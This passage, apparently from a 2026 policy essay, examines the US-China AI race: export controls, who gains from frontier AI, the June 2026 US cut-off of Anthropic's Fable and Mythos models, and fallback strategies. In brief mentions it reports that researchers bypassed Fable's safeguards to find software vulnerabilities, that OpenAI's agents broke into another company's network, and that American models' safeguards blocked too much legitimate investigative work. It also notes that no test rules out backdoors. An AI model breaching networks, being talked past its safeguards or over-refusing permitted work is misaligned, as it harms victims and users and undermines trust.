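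The Chinese state has not gathered the country's compute into one project either. A national programme encourages companies to build data centres in the interior, where energy is cheap, but many companies own and use them. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger, one of the largest AI sites in China, had taken only about 11% of Huawei's 910C chips by August 2026. Even if the government pooled all of China's compute, any American lab with more than a ninth of the US total would still have more.

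eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported that Chinese experts were modest about their chances at the start of 2026. Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, saw less than a 20% chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. However, people who want more chips and money have a reason to make pessimistic forecasts.

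On balance, China's companies are trying to build AGI, while its government is mainly trying to spread the use of AI and stop depending on foreigners. That could change quickly, because Beijing can redirect its technology companies and would be most likely to do so after a visible American leap. But the claim that the United States must race because China is already racing for superintelligence goes beyond the public evidence.

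### What export controls have done

Every estimate of the chip controls' effect involves guesswork, because nobody can observe what China would have done if it had been free to buy American chips after 2022. The controls' effect on computing power is the easiest to see. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money, but the ban on advanced chips. In 2026, Huawei put off selling its AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

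Chinese chipmakers are short of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips fast enough to keep them from sitting idle. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to go from nearly 3 times Huawei's to 9 times over the same period. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

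Loosening the controls could undo much of this. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculated that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

The controls have had much less visible effect on the models. Chinese developers were a few months behind in 2024 and still were in late 2026. They have also begun to manage without American hardware. Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train them, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by the delivery company Meituan that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips.

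But this record reflects controls with large holes. The White House said in July that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. Chris McGuire, who follows chip policy at the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* that China relies increasingly on American technology to avoid falling more than six to eight months behind. If he is right, stricter enforcement could still widen the gap.

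The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres will test this. Until then, the law did not limit how much American computing power Chinese companies could rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* found in May that nobody outside the cloud companies knew how much Chinese companies were renting, so the government closed this gap in the law without knowing how large it was.

Early forecasts are that the rule will hurt Chinese AI developers. Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind as the chip rules and a crackdown on distillation take effect, according to *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all overseas access to Nvidia's chips.

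Slower releases would widen the gap even if each new model were as competitive at launch as the last. Suppose a Chinese developer launches a model two months behind the frontier. If its next model comes six months later, the gap grows to eight months just before that release. If the next model takes a year, the gap grows to fourteen months, unless another Chinese company releases something better in the meantime.

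The rule took effect on 19 November, so the models that Chinese companies had released by early December are not evidence of whether it works. If China's best models are still only a few months behind at the end of 2027, either Chinese developers will have got around the rule or they will have needed rented American chips less than the US government believed.

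## Who gains when frontier AI is built at home

The White House promises Americans that winning the AI race will make them richer and safer. The fair test of that promise is to compare Americans with people in other rich countries that buy American AI, not with Americans who have no AI.

Citizens could gain from profits, wages and tax revenue from AI companies, which mostly stay in the producing country. They could also gain from cheaper or better services, but those reach users wherever they live. Security gains can be national or shared. A government can keep a weapon to itself, but when AI finds a flaw in a web browser, fixing it protects everyone who uses the browser.

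### How much of the value innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep only about 2.2% of the value their innovations create, according to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*. This is an average for American businesses outside farming since the Second World War. Innovators start with about 7% of the value, but their share shrinks as competitors catch up. If an innovator lost a fifth of its share every year, its share would fall from 7% to about 2.3% after five years and less than 1% after ten.

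Suppose AI creates $1,000 of value, and two countries each make up a quarter of the world economy. One builds the AI and the other imports it. Each country's users gain in proportion to the size of its economy, and all the profits go to the country that built the AI.

| Share innovators keep | Producing country gains | Importing country gains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2% | $267 | $245 | 1.09 |
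| 7% | $303 | $233 | 1.3 |
| 50% | $625 | $125 | 5 |
| 90% | $925 | $25 | 37 |

If AI is like the average innovation, producing it increases a large country's gain by only about 9%. Profits matter more to a small country. One with a fortieth of the world economy would gain $24 as a user for every $22 it earned in profits as the producer, so producing the AI would nearly double its gain.

These figures overstate the producing country's gain in one respect, because foreigners own some of the shares in American AI companies. They are also based on the assumption that the importing country uses AI as well as the producer does, which may not be true.

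AI companies may keep a larger share of the value they create than the average innovator does, because so few of them can afford to train a frontier model. But if a rival can give away a nearly equal model within a few months, the leader can't keep prices high for long, so users benefit greatly from the short lag that worries advocates of dominance.

### What the building boom has added so far

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated how much richer the boom has made the United States. He used FRB/US, the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy, to compare what happened with a simulation in which spending on data centres and their equipment had stayed on its earlier trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP but had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

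Imports explain most of the difference. Furman assumes that Americans buy 75% of what goes into the build-out from abroad, including about 90% of the computers, so most of the money pays for production in other countries. An American designer such as Nvidia can still earn a large profit on a chip made in Taiwan.

The stock market boom has raised GDP about as much as the data centres have, since people tend to spend more when their shares go up. Together they raised GDP by about 0.6% and lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 percentage points. The extra GDP comes to roughly $200 billion a year, or about $600 per American, though Americans with no shares will have received much less of it.

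Outside data centres, computers and communications equipment, private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and construction spending on factories fell 22% in a year. Brainard (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Structural Shifts and Monetary Policy*, describes how AI companies could cause this by demanding so much capital that they raise the cost of borrowing for everyone else. AI need not be the only cause, but it may be part of the reason some Americans can't afford a mortgage.

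The economists Paul Krugman and Noah Smith disagree about how much workers have gained from the AI boom. Krugman calls AI a technology "of, by and for oligarchs" and says corporations have never spent so much to create so few jobs. Only about a third of the cost of a data centre is construction, and total spending on non-residential construction has barely grown. In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, Smith (2026) replies that construction employment has risen since late 2022, most of all in the trades that data centres need, and that construction workers' real wages have risen too. Both could be right if electricians have moved to data centres from factories that are no longer being built. In that case, the boom would have helped raise their wages but contributed less to the number of jobs.

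The government collects little directly from AI companies' profits. If the companies kept $22 of every $1,000 in value they created, the 21% federal corporate tax would raise less than $5. The United States can also tax engineers' salaries and investors' gains, which an importing country mostly can't. But the importer can charge sales tax on AI subscriptions and tax the extra profits its own businesses make from AI.

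### Services and security

Better services could be worth far more than the profits, but so far they are hard to find in American statistics. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) report that Americans are adopting AI quickly, although most firms use it lightly or not at all. They find that its effect on productivity appears small, and think the recent rise in productivity probably began for other reasons. Furman sees some signs of a productivity gain from AI but calls them "debatable and not large". American businesses have not yet gained an obvious advantage from being in the country that builds the best models.

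GDP leaves out some of what users gain from AI, because a free chatbot adds little to GDP however helpful its answers are. Smith makes a similar point about the internet. Krugman predicted in 1998 that its impact would be no greater than the fax machine's, but economists later found that households gained a lot from good internet access and from online shopping, which people outside the United States also use.

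Importers also share some of the costs. Demand from AI companies has raised the price of memory chips, and manufacturers are passing the increase on to buyers of consumer electronics, according to Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Federal Reserve's blog. A Brazilian who buys a phone therefore helps pay for the AI boom, even if Brazil has few of its data centres.

Security is the best reason to want the developer at home, partly because a lead gives early warning. When Anthropic released Mythos in April 2026 only to a vetted group of defensive partners, everyone else had to wait. A government also has more power over a developer on its own territory, and can keep military uses for itself and its allies. Both advantages are hard to value in dollars.

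### Costs near the data centres

People who live near a data centre bear some of its burdens whether or not they use AI. They worry most about electricity. Whether their bills go up depends largely on who pays for new power lines and substations.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so it charges 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover them. A data centre then buys another 2 billion kilowatt-hours a year. If the utility spends $100 million a year on new equipment and charges everyone the same rate, the price falls to 9.2 cents, because the data centre helps pay for the existing grid. If the equipment costs $400 million a year, the price rises to 11.7 cents. If the data centre closes after the utility has committed to even the cheaper equipment, the remaining customers pay 11 cents. Residents are better protected from these increases when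 the utility makes the data centre pay for its own connection and sign a long contract.

That example covers only the fixed costs. A large new customer can also push up the price of the power itself if the utility has to run more expensive power stations.

Water is a more local problem. Many data centres cool their computers by evaporating water, which matters a lot in a dry county and very little beside a large river. A data centre also takes up land and employs few people once it is built, though it may pay a lot in property tax if the county hasn't waived it.

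Many Americans don't want an AI data centre nearby. In a March 2026 Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults, 65% opposed building one in their community, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% water use, according to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction*. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found less opposition, with 49% against, 21% in favour and 30% neutral. Both polls measure what people fear, which may differ from what they end up paying.

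These burdens come from hosting data centres rather than from leading in AI. A country that insists on running imported models in its own data centres bears them too, and American companies can spare the United States some of them by building in places such as Qatar.

### Who loses if the boom ends

Investors are betting that AI companies will keep much more of the value they create than the innovators Nordhaus studied did. Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in American public companies' value since ChatGPT came out. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) reports Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the AI build-out will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, an average of about 3.6% of American GDP a year. That is a larger share of the economy than the railway boom took. Brookings' *Financing the AI buildout* (2026) warns that companies increasingly pay for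 the build-out with forms of debt that hide the real risk.

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) say the five largest American technology companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. The companies invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasters expected them to invest about twice that in 2026.

Nordhaus studied a similar bet, the roughly $6 trillion rise in the value of American "new economy" companies from 1995 to 2000. He showed that the rise could make sense if productivity growth in their industries had tripled, from 5% to 15% a year, and the companies could keep 90% of the gains. But he estimated that innovators keep 2.2%, and the market crashed soon afterwards.

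If AI companies keep only a little of the value AI creates, their shareholders and lenders, many of them American, will bear most of the losses, while users abroad will still have cheap AI. If the companies keep a lot of it, shareholders will do well because customers are paying high prices. For an American whose pension is invested in these companies and whose business uses their products, gains on one will partly offset losses on the other.

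Furman's simulation suggests that if the data centre boom ended and the AI stock gains disappeared, growth would fall by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point in the second, well short of a recession. But Furman says in *What If?* that the model handles the financial system poorly and tends to show small responses to any change. It would therefore be most likely to underestimate events such as a crash that spread through hidden debts.

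### If AI replaces most workers

Nordhaus's average comes from an economy in which people did most of the work. New technology made them more productive, competition passed most of the savings on to customers, and customers had wages to spend. If AI replaced most workers, the money employers now pay in wages could go to the owners of models, chips and data centres instead. If only a few companies could supply that AI, they might keep half the value or more. The producing country in the earlier example would then gain at least five times as much as the importer.

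Replacing workers would not by itself produce such profits. If a dozen companies sold equally good AI, they would undercut one another until most of the value went to customers as cheaper goods. People with no wages or savings would still have trouble buying those goods. The owners of scarce chips or power stations might also collect the profits that AI developers lost.

The profits from frontier AI, however large, would belong to shareholders, who don't have to be citizens of the leading country. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in American technology companies, so Norwegians would get some of the money. An American with no savings would get none of it unless the government taxed the profits and spent the revenue on people like him.

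For a country that imports AI, the worst case is that its workers lose their wages to a foreign company that the country can hardly tax. This is the strongest economic argument for leading in AI, but ordinary citizens of the leading country benefit only if their government is willing and able to tax some of the richest companies in history. There is little sign so far of workers losing wages on this scale. Carollo and colleagues describe AI's effects on the American labour market as small and somewhat mixed.

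### What people want

Americans like the idea of leading in AI, but most put safety first. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June 2026 on how important it was for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. Of these, 43% said extremely or very important, 34% somewhat important, and 22% not too or not at all important. Republicans and older people cared most. The United States is ahead of China, but only 12% thought so, while 36% thought China was ahead.

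The year before, RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reported that 72% of 2,000 Americans chose 6 or more on a scale from 0 to 10 when asked a similar question. That is much higher than Pew's 43%, but close to the 77% of Pew's respondents who called American leadership at least somewhat important.

Support for AI leadership is weaker when people rate it alongside other goals. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a September poll of 2,140 adults, found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly less than half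 said the same about competing with China.

People can want both safety and leadership, so polls that ask them to choose are more revealing. In September, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That question did not mention China, but an April survey of 2,702 registered voters by Change Research did. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority still preferred stricter rules, even if that meant potentially giving China the lead, but does not give the size of that majority.

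A Politico poll in September got a less clear answer. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. "Stricter rules" may sound like less of a sacrifice than "slow down".

Small changes in the options a poll offers can change many people's answers. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels in June. It found that 57% wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was to allow it with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative included safety rules and job protections. Voters also preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%. The wording accounts for part of that margin,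 because the description of the standards mentioned preventing bioweapons, while the other option left all responsibility for illegal activity with users.

This preference for safety extends beyond the United States. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people judged policies that differed in several features at once, to estimate how much each feature mattered. Citizens of all seven countries preferred safety to innovation. On average, they also preferred international regulation to national regulation, which is in tension with some governments' claim that they are racing on their citizens' behalf.

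### Whether talk of a race changes minds

One poll suggests that mentioning China increases Americans' support for developing AI quickly. America's New Majority Project asked Americans about AI policy, had them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader, and asked again. The share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, still a minority. But the poll had no comparison group, and people who hear the same question twice may guess which answer the pollster expects.

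In a randomised experiment for GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019), researchers showed Americans different messages about an arms race with China and then compared their opinions. The messages mostly had little effect. Few Americans had used a chatbot like ChatGPT at the time, so the result might be different now.

Being in a race may affect people more than hearing about one. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development in a game, without knowing when it would end. Their choices depended on their opponent's moves and their fear of falling behind, as well as on how much they liked taking risks. If politicians and chief executives react the same way, they may take risks that most of the public, who are not in the race, would refuse.

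## Whether a supplier government can cut off the buyer

A country that buys AI from abroad avoids the cost of the race, but the seller's government can cut off its access. This was mostly a theoretical worry until June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. Customers worldwide lost access to both within hours.

### Eighteen days in June

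On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of organisations that use it to find and fix flaws in software.

The order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

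Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to stop chipmakers from supplying particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Lutnick cited a 2018 law that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a separate regulation that lets it require a licence when a product might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. He used these powers to impose restrictions that applied even to Canadians and Japanese, a breadth that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls unprecedented.

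The legal case was weak because Fable's users receive only its answers, not the model itself. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Its best argument may be that a foreign lab could copy a model's abilities by distilling its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument by pointing out that the same regulations exempt the compiled form of ordinary software, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. An American customer with staff in Canada sued on 23 June. But a foreign buyer can't rely on the courts for this kind of problem, because a lawsuit usually takes much longer than 18 days.

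Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed nothing dangerous. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official as saying the government had acted only "after begging them for hours to work with us".

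Which side was right hardly matters to a buyer abroad, because no foreign customer caused the dispute or could have prevented it by behaving better. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some observers thought the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's contract terms. If so, a hospital in Leeds could lose its software because of a dispute about American weapons.

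The damage was limited because Anthropic's other models kept working, including Claude Opus 4.8, its best model before Fable. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers of Mythos, such as the security company Dragos, also kept a preview version, but that the order shut out ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency.

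American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure were the first to regain access to Mythos. On 26 June Lutnick exempted an approved list of them, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was back on sale worldwide the next day.

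ENISA, the agency that helps protect Europe from hackers, did not get Mythos 5 until September, about three months after Anthropic had promised it. By then there was a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the agency still could not use, according to Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026). ENISA's wait was much longer than the interruption for ordinary European businesses, which lost their best model for less than three weeks.

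Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke the commitments it made in return for having them lifted. According to the German broadcaster DW, the company agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models.

### How the allies reacted

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, met in France three days after the order. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to learn from what had happened. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he said (Gillies and Ma, 2026, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*). The European Commission objected that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should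 not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). France's president, Emmanuel Macron, called the order "strictly nationalist" and promised more money for French AI (Newsday, 2026).

At the summit, delegates discussed letting some "trusted partners" use the best American models despite the ban. Diplomats told Reuters that these might be countries or companies (*G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*, 2026). Two weeks later, the EU was still negotiating for access to Mythos and using OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments would work with American AI where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere has a commercial interest in that view, but Carney and Macron had said much the same.

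### Slower and quieter kinds of pressure

A government can also pressure a buyer without cutting it off. AI companies already sort customers into tiers for models that are good at hacking, and vet those who want the full abilities. They have good reason to, since a bank's security team and a criminal might ask the same question. But tiers also make it easy to favour one country over another. *Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, mentions reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Japan's government during a trip there that selected Japanese banks would get Mythos. The essay adds that companies already give users different speeds and usage limits. A country that fell out with Washington might get slower answers without being able to prove why.

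The rules for these tiers are becoming less transparent. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites companies to show their most capable models to the US government before anyone else, and officials use a classified threshold to decide which models qualify. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* contrasts this with the EU's AI Act, which states publicly when European officials may demand access to a model. In August the White House finished its framework for these reviews but did not publish it. According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), nobody outside the process knew whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner.

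If the United States refuses to license further chip sales to a country, the chips that country already owns keep running, so it falls behind over several years rather than losing its AI at once. A non-American supplier may not be able to replace them, because the Foreign Direct Product Rule can bind it too.

Washington has considered using coalition membership in the same way. About two dozen governments, including Japan, South Korea and the EU, have signed Pax Silica, an American-led agreement to secure supplies of critical minerals, chips and AI. In August, Reuters (2026) described a draft State Department letter to 35 countries that had endorsed a related American statement on AI. According to the draft, Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. The main target was China's World AI Cooperation Organization.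 Kazakhstan had joined both that organization and Pax Silica.

The draft had no date, and Reuters could not establish when or whether the department would send it, so it shows only what some officials wanted. Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan pushed back anyway, according to bne IntelliNews' *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026). America's closer allies may have more to worry about, because the draft never names China, and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that "duplicative initiatives" could include a project that Japan and Europe set up by themselves.

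Buying from China would not remove the risk. Reuters also reported that Beijing was considering restricting foreign access to some of its leading models.

### Whether suppliers can afford to do it

Some people think buyers worry too much about being cut off, because a supplier that cuts off a customer also hurts itself. Macron warned at the G7 that American AI companies would lose value if they switched off access. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), five Democratic senators told the administration that unpredictable restrictions would drive companies and governments to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June order. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expects much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models at least slightly more than before, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*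 (2026).

This is a good reason to doubt that the United States would cut off Japan or Germany for years. The administration wants the world to run on American technology, which won't happen if customers are afraid to depend on it. But a share price reflects what investors expected and doesn't prove that customers had left. The prospect of losing customers also did not stop Lutnick in June. Officials who think they have just found a security threat are unlikely to give much weight to sales that might disappear over the next five years.

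The harm to the supplier also depends on whom it cuts off. Losing Kazakhstan's business would barely affect an American AI company. The June order hurt Americans as much as foreigners because Anthropic could not tell them apart, and about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift it. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, the next order could spare Americans, and fewer people in Washington would have a reason to complain. Short or selective cut-offs will therefore probably become easier, even if long and general ones remain too harmful to the supplier.

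### When the risk outweighs the saving

In the earlier example of comparative advantage, a country saved 30 units by importing AI instead of making it at home for 60. Suppose that it saves this much every year, but that a cut-off would cost it 300 units in lost work and emergency replacements. If *p* is the chance of a cut-off in any given year, the country's expected yearly gain from importing is

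30 − 300*p*

This reaches zero when *p* is 30/300, or 10%. If the chance is higher, the country would do better to make its own AI, even at twice the price.

Suppose the country pays 5 units a year to keep a weaker model ready as a fallback, which reduces the loss from a cut-off from 300 units to 100. The expected gain from importing is then 25 − 100*p*, so importing is worthwhile as long as *p*, the chance of a cut-off, is below 25%.

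| Yearly chance of a cut-off | Gain from importing, no fallback | Gain from importing, with fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 24 | 23 |
| 5% | 15 | 20 |
| 10% | 0 | 15 |
| 20% | −30 | 5 |
| 30% | −60 | −5 |

The fallback costs 5 units and saves 200 if there is a cut-off, so it is worth having when the chance of a cut-off exceeds 2.5%. A country can therefore want a fallback even if it is fairly confident in its supplier.

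A fallback helps a buyer much less if the same government order could take it away too. If that happened in half of all cut-offs, the average loss would be 200 units instead of 100, and importing would stop being worthwhile at a 12.5% chance of a cut-off, not much better than with no fallback. In June a customer of Anthropic could switch to OpenAI, but on 26 June OpenAI also limited its newest model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners after talks with the administration. Having a second American supplier therefore protects a buyer much better against a company's mistakes than against the American government.

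Nobody knows the value of *p*. June's order was the first known case of the United States using export controls on a particular frontier model, and one case in the four years since ChatGPT came out is too few to give a reliable rate. The cost of a cutoff is easier to estimate. If a year without AI would cost 300 units and the harm built up evenly, 18 days would cost about 15. A country could lose that much every year and still keep half of what it saved by importing.

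The harm might not build up evenly, though. A marketing agency can go three weeks without AI, but a hospital that uses it to read scans may suffer most on the first day. Governments are also most likely to cut each other off during a crisis, when the buyer can least do without AI. The calculation should therefore use the harm from losing AI at the worst time, not on an average day.

A fallback also has to be ready before anyone needs it. In June the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every program that sent requests to Fable, including automated ones, and to check whether their own rules let them switch to another model without testing it first (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A company that starts making this list on the evening of the cut-off saves much less than 200 units.

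### Building a fallback at home

Several governments want sovereign AI. *Against Comparative Advantage* supports building national models, though it accepts the usual objection that these governments could never catch up with American companies. It argues that access to American frontier AI should remain the priority, with a state-backed lab providing an "always-on fallback" for when that access fails. The lab would improve open models instead of competing with the best closed ones. It would be useful even in years without a cut-off, because a buyer with a decent alternative can bargain for better terms.

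The essay's title refers to South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank advised South Korea against building a steel industry, since it had almost no iron ore and neighboring Japan had the most efficient producer in the world. By 1981 the Bank was calling South Korea's POSCO the most efficient. But for every POSCO there may be several failed state projects that get less attention. Steelmaking also changes slowly enough for a newcomer to catch up, while a frontier model is out of date within months. Still, the argument doesn't depend on POSCO, because a fallback that is a year behind can still be worth 5 units.

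Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), published four months before the June order, offers a wider choice of four strategies:

- Specialise: become indispensable in one part of the supply chain, as the Netherlands is through ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. This takes a large investment, and a foreign company may buy the result, as Google bought Britain's DeepMind in 2014.
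- Align: commit to one superpower in exchange for privileged access, as the United Arab Emirates has done with the United States. The country then has little protection if the superpower's priorities change.
- Share: pool money and bargaining power with other countries, as the EU does. Members have to trust each other and agree on who gets what.
- Hedge: combine several foreign suppliers and build at home only what is essential, as Japan does. This needs a lot of expertise, and it may annoy all the suppliers.

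Lutnick's June order treated citizens of Britain, Canada and Japan the same as everyone else's, even though these countries are among the closest allies of the United States. Chatham House recommends that aligned countries get written guarantees of access. These might help, but a government can usually get out of a guarantee by citing national security.

Specialising is an unreliable source of leverage. The Dutch could in theory threaten to withhold ASML's machines, but *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that such a threat works only if the country can withstand US retaliation, and few could. Hedging worked best in June, when customers whose software could switch models lost some quality but little else.

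Brookings proposes what it calls "modular sovereignty". Middle powers would jointly pay for what needs scale, such as large training runs and data centres, while each country kept control of its own applications. They would keep buying American models and use Chinese open-weight ones where that was safe. They would focus on AI for factories, hospitals, railways and power grids, where American companies are less entrenched and buyers may reject a Chinese supplier at any price.

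Sharing makes a fallback much cheaper. If five countries split the cost of 5 units a year, each pays 1, and the fallback is worth having once the chance of a cut-off passes 0.5%. But they can share only the cost of developing the model, because in a general cut-off they would need enough chips for all five to run it at once.

Brookings wants governments to provide much of the demand through their ordinary purchases. EU public authorities spend about 2 trillion euros a year on goods, services and works, and a binding promise to spend some of that on the coalition's products would help companies borrow. The plan is modelled on the Airbus project, which had a company responsible for delivering aircraft and customers committed to buying them. Gaia-X, a European cloud project, lacked both and never produced a competitor to the American companies. Even so, Brookings expects the plan to need several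 hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than the tens of billions that European governments can currently offer.

### The chips are still American

Japan's Noetra is a well-supported national project, but its plans depend on American chips. It has investment from 44 companies and organisations, and engineers from firms such as Sony and Honda are helping it develop models for robots and factories. It plans to have a general model around fiscal year 2028 and a robotics model around 2030. Japan would own the models and the factory data behind them. However, Noetra plans to train them on about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which the American government could refuse to license.

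The EU has the same problem and is moving more slowly. In February 2025 it announced a 20-billion-euro fund for AI "gigafactories", or very large data centres. It invited bids only in July 2026, when it offered up to 10 billion euros of public money for as many as seven sites. Private investors are expected to add at least 20 billion. The first gigafactories should open around the middle of 2028. By comparison, five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion this year, much of it on AI.

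Those figures rule out catching up with the American build-out, but a fallback only has to keep hospitals, banks and power companies working for as long as a cut-off lasts, and a few large data centres might manage that. Depending on foreign chips is also safer than depending on foreign models, because the US government can cut off a model by ordering a company to close an account, but that wouldn't stop a chip already running in Osaka. Brookings suggests stockpiling chips to gain more time. The buyer would still fall behind in a long dispute, but it would have years to find another supplier or reach a settlement.

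Until 2028, most of Europe's practical protection will have to come from open-weight models, since no government can withdraw a copy that a customer already has. The White House also left open models out of its August framework for reviewing new releases, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen, as RUSI notes. American companies need this kind of fallback too. When OpenAI's agents broke into another company's network in July, the victim had to use a Chinese model to investigate because the safeguards on American models blocked too much of the work.

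Open-weight models still need chips and updates. Most of the best ones are Chinese, so a power company that downloads one to guard against a US cutoff has to consider whether someone in China trained it to behave harmfully.

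## Whether a model built under a rival government can be trusted

A power company that downloads a Chinese model as a fallback has to trust the model's developers, who answer to a government that might one day want to cause a blackout. Many American companies already run Chinese models for work such as answering customers and writing software.

The risk of using a Chinese model depends on where it runs and what its users let it do. Users who run it on their own machines keep their data out of China and can test and retrain the model to deal with censorship and insecure code. But no current test can show that a model, Chinese or American, has no backdoor (hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers).

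### Three companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, had spent seven months collecting documents and briefings, mainly about three companies.

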